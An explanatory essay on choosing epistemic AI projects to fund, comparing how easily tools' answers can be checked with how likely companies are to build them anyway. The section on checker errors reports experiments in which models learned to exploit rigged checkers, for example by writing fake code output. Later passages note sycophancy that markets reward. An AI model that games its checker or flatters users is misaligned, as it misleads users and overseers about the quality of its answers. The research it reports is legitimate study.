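# Choosing epistemic AI projects to fund when the easiest to check are the likeliest to be built anyway

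## The choice funders face

Epistemic AI means AI systems and tools meant to help people form accurate beliefs and make well-informed decisions. It includes systems that estimate the probability of future events, summarise research or advise on policy. Some already reach the public as commercial software. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes language models that often replace traditional search and that people frequently use for personal and highly specialised advice. A foundation that wants more or better epistemic tools has to decide which ones need its money. That decision depends heavily on the tools' verifiability, meaning how quickly, cheaply and reliably someone can tell whether an answer is right, or better than another.

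Four imaginary tools show the range. One is a forecaster that estimates the probability of events in the coming month, such as a parliament passing a certain bill. When the month ends, anyone can score the forecast against the ground truth (the fact or settled outcome), which here is whether the bill passed.

Another is an assistant for coding-heavy research, which writes and runs the programs a study depends on. Its checker (whatever scores an answer in training or evaluation) can be a test suite, a set of automatic tests that a program passes or fails in seconds. The tests don't check whether the study asked a good question, but they cover a large part of the work.

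A tool that weighs conflicting studies is harder to score. Suppose a dozen trials of a reading programme disagree about whether it helps. A reader can check that the tool reported each trial correctly, but competent reviewers differ on whether it gave the right weight to a small careful trial against a large sloppy one. A new trial that settled the matter might take years, if anybody paid for it.

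An AI adviser on strategic or conceptual questions is the hardest to check. A government that asks it how to approach a treaty on AI will follow one course and never see where the others would have led. A question such as which AI systems deserve moral consideration may have no outcome to check the answer against.

The forecaster and the research assistant are mostly easy to check and the other two mostly hard, but these are differences of degree. The forecaster's answers about 2050 are hard to check, and the strategic adviser's answers will usually contain some facts and sums that a reader can check.

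### Where the debate came from

The proposal to build such tools deliberately, for the public good, took shape in early 2024. Lukas Finnveden's list of possible projects, Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), appeared that January with thanks to the researcher Carl Shulman for many of the ideas. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies how to prepare for rapid AI progress.) In May, Benjamin Todd's *The most interesting startup idea I've seen recently* (2024) proposed organisations that use AI to improve people's ability to know what is true. Todd credited the suggestion to Shulman and liked that such an organisation becomes more useful as the underlying AI improves. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Shulman said that capable AI might not be enough, because society could still need a lot of work on its ability to trust, verify and test AI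 advice.

In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (August 2024), Finnveden advised against wasting effort on work that industry or greater computing power will soon overtake. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), argued that markets will supply valuable AI applications fairly soon after they become feasible, but will leave gaps that deliberate investment can fill. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) considered a future in which AI systems do much of the research and development themselves. Anyone with enough computing power could then build strong epistemic tools quickly, and the main difficulty would be getting people to trust the right ones and keeping the tools accurate where accuracy is hard to check.

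### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Philanthropists tend to choose causes out of familiarity or emotional connection, according to Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025). Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, prefers to compare causes on importance, neglectedness and tractability. Holden Karnofsky developed this framework around 2013, and Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014, as the wiki entry *ITN framework* records. The best-known version is 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, which breaks the good that an extra dollar does into three ratios:

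good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The first ratio is importance, the value of solving the problem. The second is tractability, or how much of the problem a given percentage increase in effort would solve. 80,000 Hours calls this solvability. The third is neglectedness, which is high when others spend little, because a dollar is then a larger share of the total.

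Neglectedness can greatly affect how much good a grant does. Suppose, to use invented figures, that others spend $100 million a year on short-range forecasters and $1 million on strategic advisers. A grant of $100,000 raises spending on forecasters by 0.1% and spending on advisers by 10%. If the two problems matter equally, and respond equally to the same percentage increase, the grant does a hundred times as much good when spent on advisers. This assumes diminishing returns, since people take the best opportunities first and later money achieves less. 80,000 Hours thinks the decline is most likely logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of effort produces about the same amount of progress.

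Not everyone accepts neglectedness as a multiplier. Arepo (2017), in *Against neglectedness*, points out that the middle terms of the formula cancel, so it only restates "good done per dollar" in a longer form. He adds that the formula breaks down when nobody has yet spent anything on a problem, since any increase from zero is infinite in percentage terms. He also objects that diminishing returns are an empirical matter and should not be part of the definition. A vaccine, for example, yields little until it is finished, so the money that completes the work is worth no less than the money that began it. An AI adviser might well be similar, yielding little until it is reliable enough to use.

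These objections to the formula seem right, but it is still useful as a list of things to estimate. Consistent with them, Coefficient Giving now gives significantly more weight to importance than it did a decade ago, and somewhat less to tractability, which it found hard to predict. It will also fund work in a crowded field if the field is important enough.

Funders ultimately want to know a grant's counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens with the grant and what would have happened without it. If a grant produces a good forecaster in January and a company would have released an equally good one in July, the grant adds six months of use, plus the effect of any other differences between the two products, such as price or openness. A rough guide to this impact is neglectedness, which means how little money and effort others put into a problem now or will put in later. For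 AI tools, both the current and future amounts are hard to measure.

80,000 Hours divides present effort on a problem into direct effort, by groups that set out to solve it, and indirect effort, by groups with other aims. Epistemic AI gets a great deal of indirect effort. A company that trains a better general-purpose model, for example, has probably also improved the tool for weighing conflicting studies, without budgeting for one. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort and treats indirect effort as lowering a problem's solvability, because other groups will already have tried many of the promising approaches. A funder who counts only the handful of charities working on evidence synthesis will overestimate what a grant can add. 80,000 Hours says it has no general method for future effort, but suggests considering where resources are heading as well as where they are now.

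Verifiability makes the comparison harder still because it affects two factors in the formula in opposite directions. Easy checking makes a target more tractable, since the grantee can see which attempts work, but probably less neglected, since companies can see that too. A hard-to-check target is less tractable and probably more neglected, so a lack of competitors is weak evidence by itself. 80,000 Hours warns that neglectedness is a good sign only when others stay away for bad reasons. It gives the example of ageing, which accounts for almost two-thirds of ill health worldwide. Few institutes study its causes, partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard. Companies may be avoiding the strategic adviser for a similarly good reason.

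### From easy checking to a smaller counterfactual impact

The argument against funding checkable tools is that a grant adds less when it pays for something companies would have built at about the same time anyway. The reasoning is that when a checker can score answers, developers can train models on the scores and use the scores to show buyers their progress, and the prospect of sales then leads companies to invest. Each step in this argument is an empirical claim that could be false, and some steps are stronger than others.

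The link from scoring to training is the best supported. Jason Wei claims in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and Forethought attributes the quality of coding agents partly to their excellent access to ground truth. But AI can still improve at tasks that lack a good checker. Forethought expects the general good sense of the underlying models to make most epistemic tools somewhat useful, and expects the shortage of ground truth to become a problem when developers try to make the tools very good. If so, companies may well produce a passable strategic adviser without philanthropic funding. A grant could help make that adviser excellent, though progress is hardest to see at that stage.

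A good score is less certain to win buyers. Forethought thinks it will for forecasting, because a powerful forecaster can build an impressive record that outsiders can read. Human forecasting is a discouraging precedent. Forecasters can keep score of their accuracy, but Finnveden notes that the practice has not caught on widely. He guesses that good forecasting habits help, but not enough for an outsider to beat an experienced professional, and that professions change their habits slowly. He expects AI forecasters to be adopted more easily, since people already measure AI performance in numbers. That is plausible, but still a guess. Buyers also pay for tools without a convincing score, as the wide use of language models for advice suggests.

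The step from buyers to investment depends on who benefits. Forethought says, without giving figures, that appetite for investment in forecasting "probably already exists". An investment fund will pay for better price forecasts, but few customers have much incentive to pay for a forecast of whether some new technology will cause a catastrophe, because nearly everyone would share the benefit. Commercial investment in forecasting could therefore be large and still miss the questions that a foundation cares about. Finnveden finds it equally easy to imagine leading AI developers working continuously on forecasting and strategic analysis or spending almost everything on technical research. Market pressure may also support more hard-to-check work than the chain implies. In the replies to *AI for AI for Epistemics*, one commenter expects wider business use to reward systems more for being correct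 than for being pleasant. But businesses would have to notice which answers are correct, and they often could not do so for a tool that weighs conflicting studies.

A grant may still matter where companies also invest, because it can get a tool built sooner. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think nobody is likely to bring a key application forward by decades. The possible gain may be only weeks or a few months for the most obviously lucrative applications, but many months or even years for those that have weaker incentives or are harder to envision. This broadly supports the argument that a grant adds less where commercial incentives are stronger. They add, however, that during rapid progress a short gain can matter a great deal if it means that a protective tool arrives before the danger it protects against. A funder who accepts that has to ask when a tool would be built without the grant, as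 well as whether it would be.

A checkable field can also contain neglected parts. For forecasting, Forethought suggests data infrastructure, such as language models trained only on text from before a fixed date, which would let researchers test methods on questions whose answers the model does not know. Companies that compete to sell forecasts may have little reason to build and share this infrastructure, so it may be a good use of a grant even if building a forecaster would be a poor one.

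### Two ways to get it wrong

A funder can pay for what would have come anyway. Suppose a foundation spends $2 million on the coding-heavy research assistant, and a few months later a large developer releases a general coding agent that does the same work better. The foundation has lost its money, and some able people have lost a year. It will at least have learned something, because the rival product is there for everyone to see. (It is not proof. The developer might have copied the grantee's ideas, in which case the grant did more than it appears.)

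The other error is to fund a project that never works and not find out. Suppose the foundation spends the same $2 million on the strategic adviser. The adviser's reports read well, its users in government say it sharpened their thinking, and the foundation renews the grant. None of this shows that anyone made better decisions. Forethought thinks people are bad at judging, in the moment, whether a conceptual clarification has clarified anything, and warns that training a system on what users find helpful could easily make it persuasive instead of accurate. User satisfaction here is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the funder cares about.

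The damage may go beyond the money. Forethought uses the term epistemic misalignment for powerful tools that steer beliefs away from the truth without their users noticing. In its extreme examples, humanity might hand over its future to digital minds that are not conscious, or deny moral consideration to ones that deserve it. How much anyone can do about this is in dispute. In the exchange below Forethought's article, the philosopher and programmer Wei Dai argued that high confidence requires understanding what makes philosophical reasoning good, and asked for an explicit warning that lesser measures leave a risk of catastrophic philosophical error. The reply was that the article aims at measures that help somewhat, and that success would depend partly on luck.

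A funder that guards against one of these errors tends to become more prone to the other. A foundation that insists on measurable results will drift towards tools that companies also want to build, while one that looks for areas nobody else is working in will collect projects like the strategic adviser, where it may not be able to tell success from failure. Forethought suggests one use of money that partly avoids this problem. Organisations with good incentives but small budgets could concentrate on publishing evaluations of epistemic tools, which may cost less than building the tools and would give larger developers a reason to make theirs more accurate. For the strategic adviser, though, someone would first have to work out how to evaluate it fairly.

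## How to grade a target by how easily its answers can be checked

The usual way to train a model on a checker's scores is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a term that *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open language models, introduced for tasks such as mathematics. The model attempts a question several times, the checker scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break each round into four steps:

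1. Sample. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, for example eight versions of a program.
2. Score. The checker gives each answer a reward, often 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. Compare. The training algorithm works out how far each score lies above or below the group's average.
4. Update. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that above-average answers become more likely and below-average ones less likely.

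Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, write the goal of the whole process in symbols. The developer looks for the parameters θ that

maximise the average of R(x, y) − β × KL(π_θ, π_ref)

Here x is a question, y is an answer from the model π_θ, and R is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The KL term measures how far the model has drifted from a reference version, π_ref, and β sets the penalty for drifting. In practice the developer has only the checker's estimate of R.

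The comparison in step 3 also has a simple formula:

advantage of an answer = (its score − the group's average score) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose two of the eight programs pass. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing program has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. The update favours whatever the two passing programs did differently.

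If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that such groups are common even when the checker is correct. Rad and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion, from a mathematical model of the process, that training never starts to work if the model being trained never produces a right answer, because there is nothing to strengthen.

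A missing score has the same effect. A forecast about 2050 gets no reward until 2050, so the process stops at step 2. A useful score has to separate better answers from worse ones, so a developer couldn't solve this by giving every forecast the same provisional score. All the advantages would again be zero.

### When the checker makes mistakes

Even checkers for mathematics and code make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four set-ups of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that differed from the reference answer only in how they were written. (A checker that compares text may reject 0.5 when the reference answer is 1/2.) Test suites for code tend to make the opposite mistake and accept wrong answers. On 28.5% of the tasks in a sample from SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair problems, an automated attacker found a repair that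 was known to be wrong but passed the tests.

False passes are a particular problem when right answers are rare. Suppose a model gets 5% of its answers right, and its checker passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 are right, and 45 of those pass. But 95 of the 950 wrong answers also pass, so only about 32% of the 140 rewarded answers are right.

| Share of the model's answers that are right | False-pass rate | Right answers rewarded, per 1,000 | Wrong answers rewarded, per 1,000 | Share of rewarded answers that are right |
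|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 5% | 1% | 45 | 9.5 | 83% |
| 50% | 10% | 450 | 50 | 90% |

The last column is the checker's precision, which matters most to someone who uses the checker as a filter. If a user keeps asking a model for answers until the checker accepts one, the chance that the accepted answer is right approaches the precision, as Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) explain in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* With the first checker in the table, the accepted answer would be wrong about two times in three.

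A low precision does less harm in training. In Rad and colleagues' model, the direction of learning depends on a different quantity:

J = share of right answers that pass − share of wrong answers that pass

For the first checker J is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and cutting the false-pass rate to 1% raises it only to 0.89. Right answers score 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.1, so the comparison step still favours right answers, even though most of the rewarded answers are wrong. Precision also rises as the model improves (third row). The model stops learning when J reaches zero, because the score then carries no information, and it gets worse when J is negative. Rad and colleagues saw the same threshold when they trained a small model to write Python programs.

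In some experiments, models tolerated a surprising number of wrong rewards. Gupta and Joshi report one in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a set of mathematics problems still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when the researchers reversed only 30%.

All this assumes that the checker's errors are random. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the errors follow a pattern. They trained models on sums with decimals and rigged the checker to pass any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it, mostly kept reasoning correctly, and stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented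 output. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under normal training. Egashira and colleagues found that such a collapse can happen even if the checker wrongly passes very few answers at first, because training makes these false passes more frequent.

Patterned errors are not always so destructive. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that when real test suites let some wrong programs through, training did not make those programs more common. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found steady damage when the answer key was wrong. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the outcome depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find an error and repeat it. The evidence is narrow, since of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, mostly on mathematics.

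If the conclusion holds more widely, it is a problem for advisory tools. Reviewers who tend to overrate confident, well-organised prose, for example, could repeatedly overrate a model's answers, because a model can write that way in reply to any question. A funder should therefore ask for examples of bad answers that pass a proposed checker, as well as its error rate, before trusting it.

### How far to trust verifier's law

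Wei's claim that ease of training is proportional to verifiability, which he published in July 2025 as "verifier's law", comes with five conditions:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good answer is.
- Speed: a checker can assess an answer in a few seconds.
- Scalability: it can assess many answers at once.
- Low noise: the score closely tracks the quality of the answer.
- Continuous reward: the score can rank many answers to the same question, instead of only passing or failing them.

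Wei gives the example of finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of a fixed size. Everyone agrees that smaller is better, and a computer can measure many candidates quickly. He expects that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem that meets all five conditions.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, gives a shorter list, based on whether an AI can practise the task. The setting has to be resettable (the model can start a new attempt), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automatic process can score each one). Efficiency largely overlaps with Wei's speed and scalability, but Wei's list doesn't include resetting, which is important for strategic advice. A government negotiates a given treaty once, and an adviser can't go back and try a different opening offer. Where practice is impossible, Karpathy thinks progress has to come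 from imitating people or from skills carrying over from other tasks, which he thinks depends on luck.

Verifier's law describes a pattern, but Wei does not measure the proportional relationship it states. His main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he observes that a benchmark that didn't meet the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. Researchers have therefore mostly tracked progress on tasks that are easy to check, and their record is weak evidence about other tasks.

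Easy checking is also not enough by itself. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Anyone with a computer can check a proposed answer in a split second, but finding the answer is practically impossible. Wei allows for such cases by limiting his law to tasks that are "possible to solve". That makes the law less likely to be wrong but also less useful to a funder, who often doesn't know in advance whether a task is possible.

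Checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. Wei points out that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and that anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but testing it would take years. The online post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* gives a mathematical example. Writing a computer program that eventually stops is trivial, but no method can decide for every program whether it will stop.

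Several people who replied to the post doubted that this matters in practice. One argued that a customer who receives code too obscure to check can send it back and ask for a clearer version. Another pointed out that the programmer may be trying to hide a flaw, and that it is much easier to confirm a flaw someone has pointed out than to confirm that there are none. Both points seem right, but they apply differently to different tools. Users can reasonably demand that a research tool show its sources and calculations. A question about treaty strategy may have no clearer answer to ask for, because every honest answer depends on guesses about how other governments will react.

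How easy a task is to check also depends on what the checker has. Kim, in *Rethinking Verifiability*, notes that a competition mathematics problem is trivial to mark with the answer key, but that marking it without the key is almost as hard as solving it. Wei uses the term "front-loading" for doing the work once so that every later check is easy. A grant can pay for that work, so a low grade for verifiability isn't necessarily permanent.

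*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) used language models to rate 17,951 tasks from a database of American occupations. Tasks that need a human body scored zero. The rest received scores from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, including how an answer can be verified, how easily a computer can simulate the setting and how soon feedback arrives. Verification was one of the two lowest-scoring dimensions. Data entry was rated the most trainable occupation, at 76 out of 100, while chief executives scored low. Three models produced very similar rankings, but this doesn't show that the rankings predict which tasks AI will learn.

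A funder could borrow the index's dimensions but should be wary of combining them, as the index does, in a simple average. A task with top marks on seven dimensions and the lowest mark for verification would still score 87.5 out of 100, even though a model would have almost nothing to learn from. Training needs every step to work, so grading a target by its weakest dimension is safer.

### Four reasons why a target is hard to check

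To respond to a low grade, a funder needs to know why the target's answers are hard to check. The truth may come late or be expensive to establish, experts may dispute it, or nobody may have agreed on what a right answer would be. Each of these obstacles needs a different remedy.

Long-range forecasts are the clearest example of answers that can only be checked late. Everybody can agree on what would make a forecast about 2050 right, and the answer will be easy to look up then. Forethought describes such questions as well defined but hard to access, and thinks that epistemic misalignment could arise there too. The remedy is to use substitutes that resolve sooner, such as shorter-range questions or past-casting, which tests a forecaster on past events that it has no information about.

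Cost is the obstacle when someone could find out the truth now or fairly soon, but only by spending a lot of money, for example on a large new trial of the reading programme. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying the result as two separate curves, and predicts a widening gap between what AI can carry out and what people can verify. Even fully automatic checking costs money. In the theorem-proving experiments in *RLVP* (2026), the graphics chips that run the model sat almost idle while ordinary processors checked each step of the proofs. Funders can help directly by paying for a trial, an answer key or more processors.

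*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) offers a proof that where people disagree about the right answer, no checker that gives fixed verdicts can be perfectly accurate. If 60% of qualified reviewers would weigh a set of trials one way and 40% the other way, any single verdict contradicts at least 40% of them. Paying for more reviewers measures the split more precisely but doesn't remove it. It would be more useful to find the fact or assumption they disagree about and, if possible, settle it. If it can't be settled, the checker could reward a tool for reporting the split accurately.

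The last obstacle is that people lack a shared standard for what would make an answer right, as with the question of which AI systems deserve moral consideration. Collecting more ratings would only measure what the raters like, so someone first has to work out what the standard should be, or narrow the question to a part that people can define.

People may also recognise quality without being able to define it. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected 317 million real judgements of 2.8 million texts, such as which papers a conference accepted and which jokes readers voted for. It compared how well fixed programs, written criteria applied by a language model, and a model trained directly on the texts and judgements could predict those judgements. In code, mathematics, journalism and law, programs and written criteria together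 captured at least 85% of the preference that the trained model could predict. In peer review, creative writing and humour, they captured 61% to 85%. A scoring guide for research advice might therefore miss a good deal of what experienced reviewers respond to. But the study measured preferences, and reviewers can accept a paper that is wrong.

The table grades the four imaginary tools from the start on this basis. The grades are rough judgements about typical questions.

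| Tool | Is there an agreed right answer? | How soon and how cheaply can anyone score it? | How might a bad answer pass? | Main obstacle | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster for the coming month | Yes | After a month, at almost no cost | By luck, on a single question | Lateness, but mild | High |
| Assistant for coding-heavy research | Yes for the programs, less so for the design of the study | In seconds for the programs, in days or weeks for the study | The tests miss a fault, or the study asks a poor question | Cost of expert review | High for code, medium for the whole study |
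| Tool that weighs conflicting studies | Usually, but experts dispute what the evidence shows | In minutes for citations, in years for a trial that settles the matter | Every citation is accurate but the weighting is poor | Dispute and cost | Medium for reporting, low for weighing |
| Strategic or conceptual adviser | Often not | After years, or never | The advice is persuasive | No agreed definition, and lateness | Low |

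Even the forecaster fails one of Wei's conditions, because its answers take a month to check rather than a few seconds. Its grade is still high because developers can train it on past questions. The research assistant's grade falls as users give it more of the work. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that the research tasks most worth delegating are also the hardest to verify, because a reviewer has to reconstruct a long chain of reasoning before judging whether it is sound.

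### Splitting evidence synthesis into parts

A single grade is a poor fit for the tool that weighs conflicting studies, because its work has several parts. For the reading programme, it has to find the trials, report what each found, decide how much each should count, and reach a conclusion.

A search for trials is partly checkable. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) found that for most questions that need extensive searching, an answer is easier to check than to find, and that the difference grows as the questions get harder. When the tool finds a trial, a reader can quickly confirm that it exists and concerns the right programme. Confirming that the tool has missed nothing is much harder, unless a specialist has already compiled a complete list.

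Reporting is even easier to check, because the reader can compare each claim with its source. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) automates this comparison. It extracts every claim from a report and scores it 1 if the cited source fully supports it, 0 for partial support and −1 for no support. The average score measures the report's accuracy.

Checks of this kind have exposed many errors. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 language models and found that they usually linked to working, relevant pages, but that those pages supported the claims less often. Accuracy fell when the models searched more. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, and another on which the best system reached only 65% for citation quality. In *Deep FinResearch Bench*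 (2026), 10% to 20% of the claims in AI-written financial reports could not be confirmed from their citations. One report said that the British competition authority had closed an inquiry into Amazon in February 2024, but the government page it cited gave the date as 3 November. Newer systems may do better, but these results show that outsiders can measure the problem, so developers can train against it.

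Citation checks are weakest on the sentences that matter most. *DEER* (2025) notes that existing checkers usually skip any claim without its own citation. They would probably skip a sentence such as "on balance, the programme helps". *DEER* traces uncited claims back to the earlier sentences they depend on and tests them against the sources cited there. This catches conclusions that no source supports, but when the sources conflict, some of them will support almost any conclusion.

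Suppose a small, careful trial of the reading programme found no gain in test scores, while a large, sloppy one found a gain of 10 points. A tool that gives the careful trial 80% of the weight would estimate a gain of 2 points, and one that gives it 20% would estimate 8 points. A school might reasonably reject the programme on the first estimate and buy it on the second, yet both tools' reports could describe the two trials perfectly and earn the same citation score.

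A developer who trains only on citation scores will therefore improve the reporting without directly training the weighing. A grant is likely to add more to the weighing than to the reporting, but a rising citation score would not show that the weighing had improved.

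## How to estimate what would be built without the grant

A target's verifiability gives only a clue to whether companies will build it. A funder can tackle the question more directly by estimating what others would build, and when. The estimate takes five steps:

1. Name the likely builders. Include companies that would sell the tool, developers whose general-purpose models could make it unnecessary, and universities or charities with other sources of money.
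2. Ask who would pay for the tool, and whether they already pay for something similar.
3. Ask whether the builder could capture the benefit, meaning whether enough of the tool's value would come back as revenue to cover the cost of making it.
4. Estimate when an equivalent would arrive without the grant. A range of dates with a probability for each is better than a single date.
5. Subtract. The grant adds the time between the grantee's tool and the equivalent, plus any lasting difference in quality, price or access.

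The best evidence for the first two steps is what investors and buyers have already spent. For forecasting tools, the sums are now substantial.

### Where commercial money is going

Mantic, a London company, adapts other developers' models to forecasting. It improves its system by testing it on historical data and grading the results. In August 2025 it announced $4 million of early funding, according to Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025). One backer was DRW, a trading firm that also makes venture investments. Mantic raised another $25 million in September 2026 from investors including Microsoft's venture fund, according to CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026). It had just outscored every human contestant in the Metaculus Cup, an online forecasting tournament.

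Mantic's competitors have also sought investment. Sooth Labs, which former Meta employees founded, was raising about $50 million in April 2026 at a valuation of roughly $335 million, according to Bloomberg's *AI Pioneers Back Startup Building Models to Predict Events* (2026). FutureSearch raised about $5.8 million in November 2024, according to Exa's *How Much Did FutureSearch Raise?* (2026), a directory page that cites a company filing. If Sooth Labs completed its round, the three companies have raised about $85 million in total. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, which closed in February 2026, planned grants totaling around $8–10 million. The two sums cover different periods and purposes, but a foundation that paid for one more general forecaster would be a small funder in an active market.

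Companies also sell the materials for building forecasters. Lightning Rod Labs turns news, company filings and other documents into training data, using what later happened as the right answer. It also sells access to a forecasting model, which Product Hunt's *Lightning Rod* describes as a service for developers of AI agents, decision tools and programs that bet on prediction markets.

Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a given event happens, are attracting professional investors. Trading on Kalshi, one of the largest, had more than tripled in six months to an annual rate of $178 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Prediction markets look to institutional investors for next phase of growth* (2026). The investment firms AQR and Susquehanna had recently advertised for specialist traders. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that River Markets had raised $8.5 million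 for a platform that lets professionals trade on several prediction markets at once. Higher trading volume lets a trader with better forecasts earn more from them, though it doesn't measure spending on forecasting tools.

The sums in coding are far larger. In April 2026, Fortune reported a $60 billion deal by SpaceX for Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. The imaginary $2 million grant for a coding-heavy research assistant would be one thirty-thousandth of that. The deal shows how strong the incentive to build coding tools is, although a company's price is not the same as its research budget.

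Spending on research assistants is harder to isolate. Coefficient Giving expects AI companies to build search and reasoning into general-purpose assistants, and research tools to stop citing nonexistent papers as the technology matures. Much of the relevant spending will therefore be part of companies' budgets for general models. Before looking for named competitors, a funder should try the newest general assistant on the problem the applicant proposes to solve.

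### Which questions buyers want answered

These investments make it very likely that companies will keep improving forecasters, but they are weaker evidence about which questions the forecasters will answer. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a co-founder of the forecasting company Preseen says that hedge funds are normally the quickest buyers. A Mantic board member told CNA that such firms "can make money off of that immediately". Both men have an interest in talking up demand, but trading on Kalshi fits their account. Its large clients mostly buy contracts on scheduled monthly events, such as the release of payroll figures.

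FutureSearch's ability to capture the benefit of its forecasts varied from question to question. The company traded on them so that their accuracy would show up as profit or loss. Its *From Forecasts to a Portfolio* describes a bet that OpenAI would have the top-ranked AI model that year. FutureSearch's forecaster put the chance at 85%, while the market price implied 59%, and the company invested $4,167. Its largest disagreement with the market, 39 percentage points, was over the number of SpaceX launches. It could invest only $60 in that bet because hardly anybody was offering to take the other side, so even a very good forecast could earn very little.

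There may be no market for the questions a foundation cares about. Where one exists, a trader often has a reason to keep a good forecast private, because publishing it would move the price. An equivalent tool could therefore exist for years without helping a health ministry. Forethought worries about "epistemic power concentration", in which whoever has the best tools uses them to gain money or political influence and then stays ahead. Some predictive tools could even be used against the people whose behavior they predict. 42AI raised $62.5 million for a model that brokerage firms use to predict how their customers will trade. Its founders pointed to regulation, monitoring and an ethics committee, but UA.News' *Israeli startup 42AI announces $62.5 million for human behavior model* notes that they did not explain what exactly would stop a broker from using the forecasts to harm customers.

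But demand is spreading beyond finance. The Straits Times reports that Mantic has worked for the British government and supplies a large American company with likely scenarios for the regulation of its industry. Once a company has built a forecaster for hedge funds, it can let a government use it for other questions at little extra cost. The neglected work may then be choosing what to forecast and explaining the results. Coefficient Giving notes that, for most people, a rise in a candidate's chances from 45% to 60% has no clear policy implication. A forecast of emissions under a particular carbon tax is more useful, but somebody has to think to ask for it. Coefficient Giving's call for proposals therefore covered tools that break a vague question into measurable ones and tools that explain the reasoning behind a forecast.

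### Checkable and profitable are different things

The argument that a grant adds less to a checkable tool depends on checkable tools being profitable. They often are, but a funder should rate checkability and profitability separately. The examples below are rough judgements.

| | Sells well | Sells poorly |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to check** | Coding agents; forecasts of payroll figures and other market events | Public benchmarks; short-range forecasts of warning signs for catastrophic risks |
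| **Hard to check** | Consulting; general advice from AI assistants | Research on which arguments lead people to the truth; advice on the moral status of AI systems |

Public benchmarks are a clear example of checkable work that lacks buyers. A benchmark is most useful when every developer can use it and no competitor controls it, which makes it hard to charge for. Forecasts of catastrophic risks also have few buyers, and they are only partly checkable. A catastrophe that has not happened gives forecasters little to score, so they have to practise on intermediate events, such as whether a laboratory reports a given kind of accident within six months.

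Projects without buyers may still get built, however. In its call for proposals, Coefficient Giving named three existing efforts to measure forecasting accuracy (ForecastBench, Bench to the Future and the Metaculus AI Benchmark). It asked anyone proposing another to make a strong case that theirs would be an improvement. The first step of the procedure includes universities and charities because a funder who counted only companies would have thought this field was nearly empty.

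Work that is hard to check can still sell well, as consulting does. A company that wants advice on whether to enter a new market chooses an adviser partly by reputation and by how convincing the advice sounds, and people can choose an AI assistant in much the same way. Forethought fears that tools for automating conceptual research could be adopted too easily, before anyone has a good way to evaluate whether they help. A grant for another general AI adviser could therefore be a poor choice, because companies would probably have built something similar anyway and the funder would struggle to show that its own version was better.

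Profitability is therefore a better guide than verifiability to whether somebody else will build a tool.

### When buyers reward the wrong answer

Buyers sometimes pay for something that makes a tool less accurate, unlike in the cases so far, where they either pay for accuracy or don't pay at all. One example is sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with its users or flatter them. Coefficient Giving says market incentives consistently favor sycophancy because it often makes users more satisfied, at least when it is mild.

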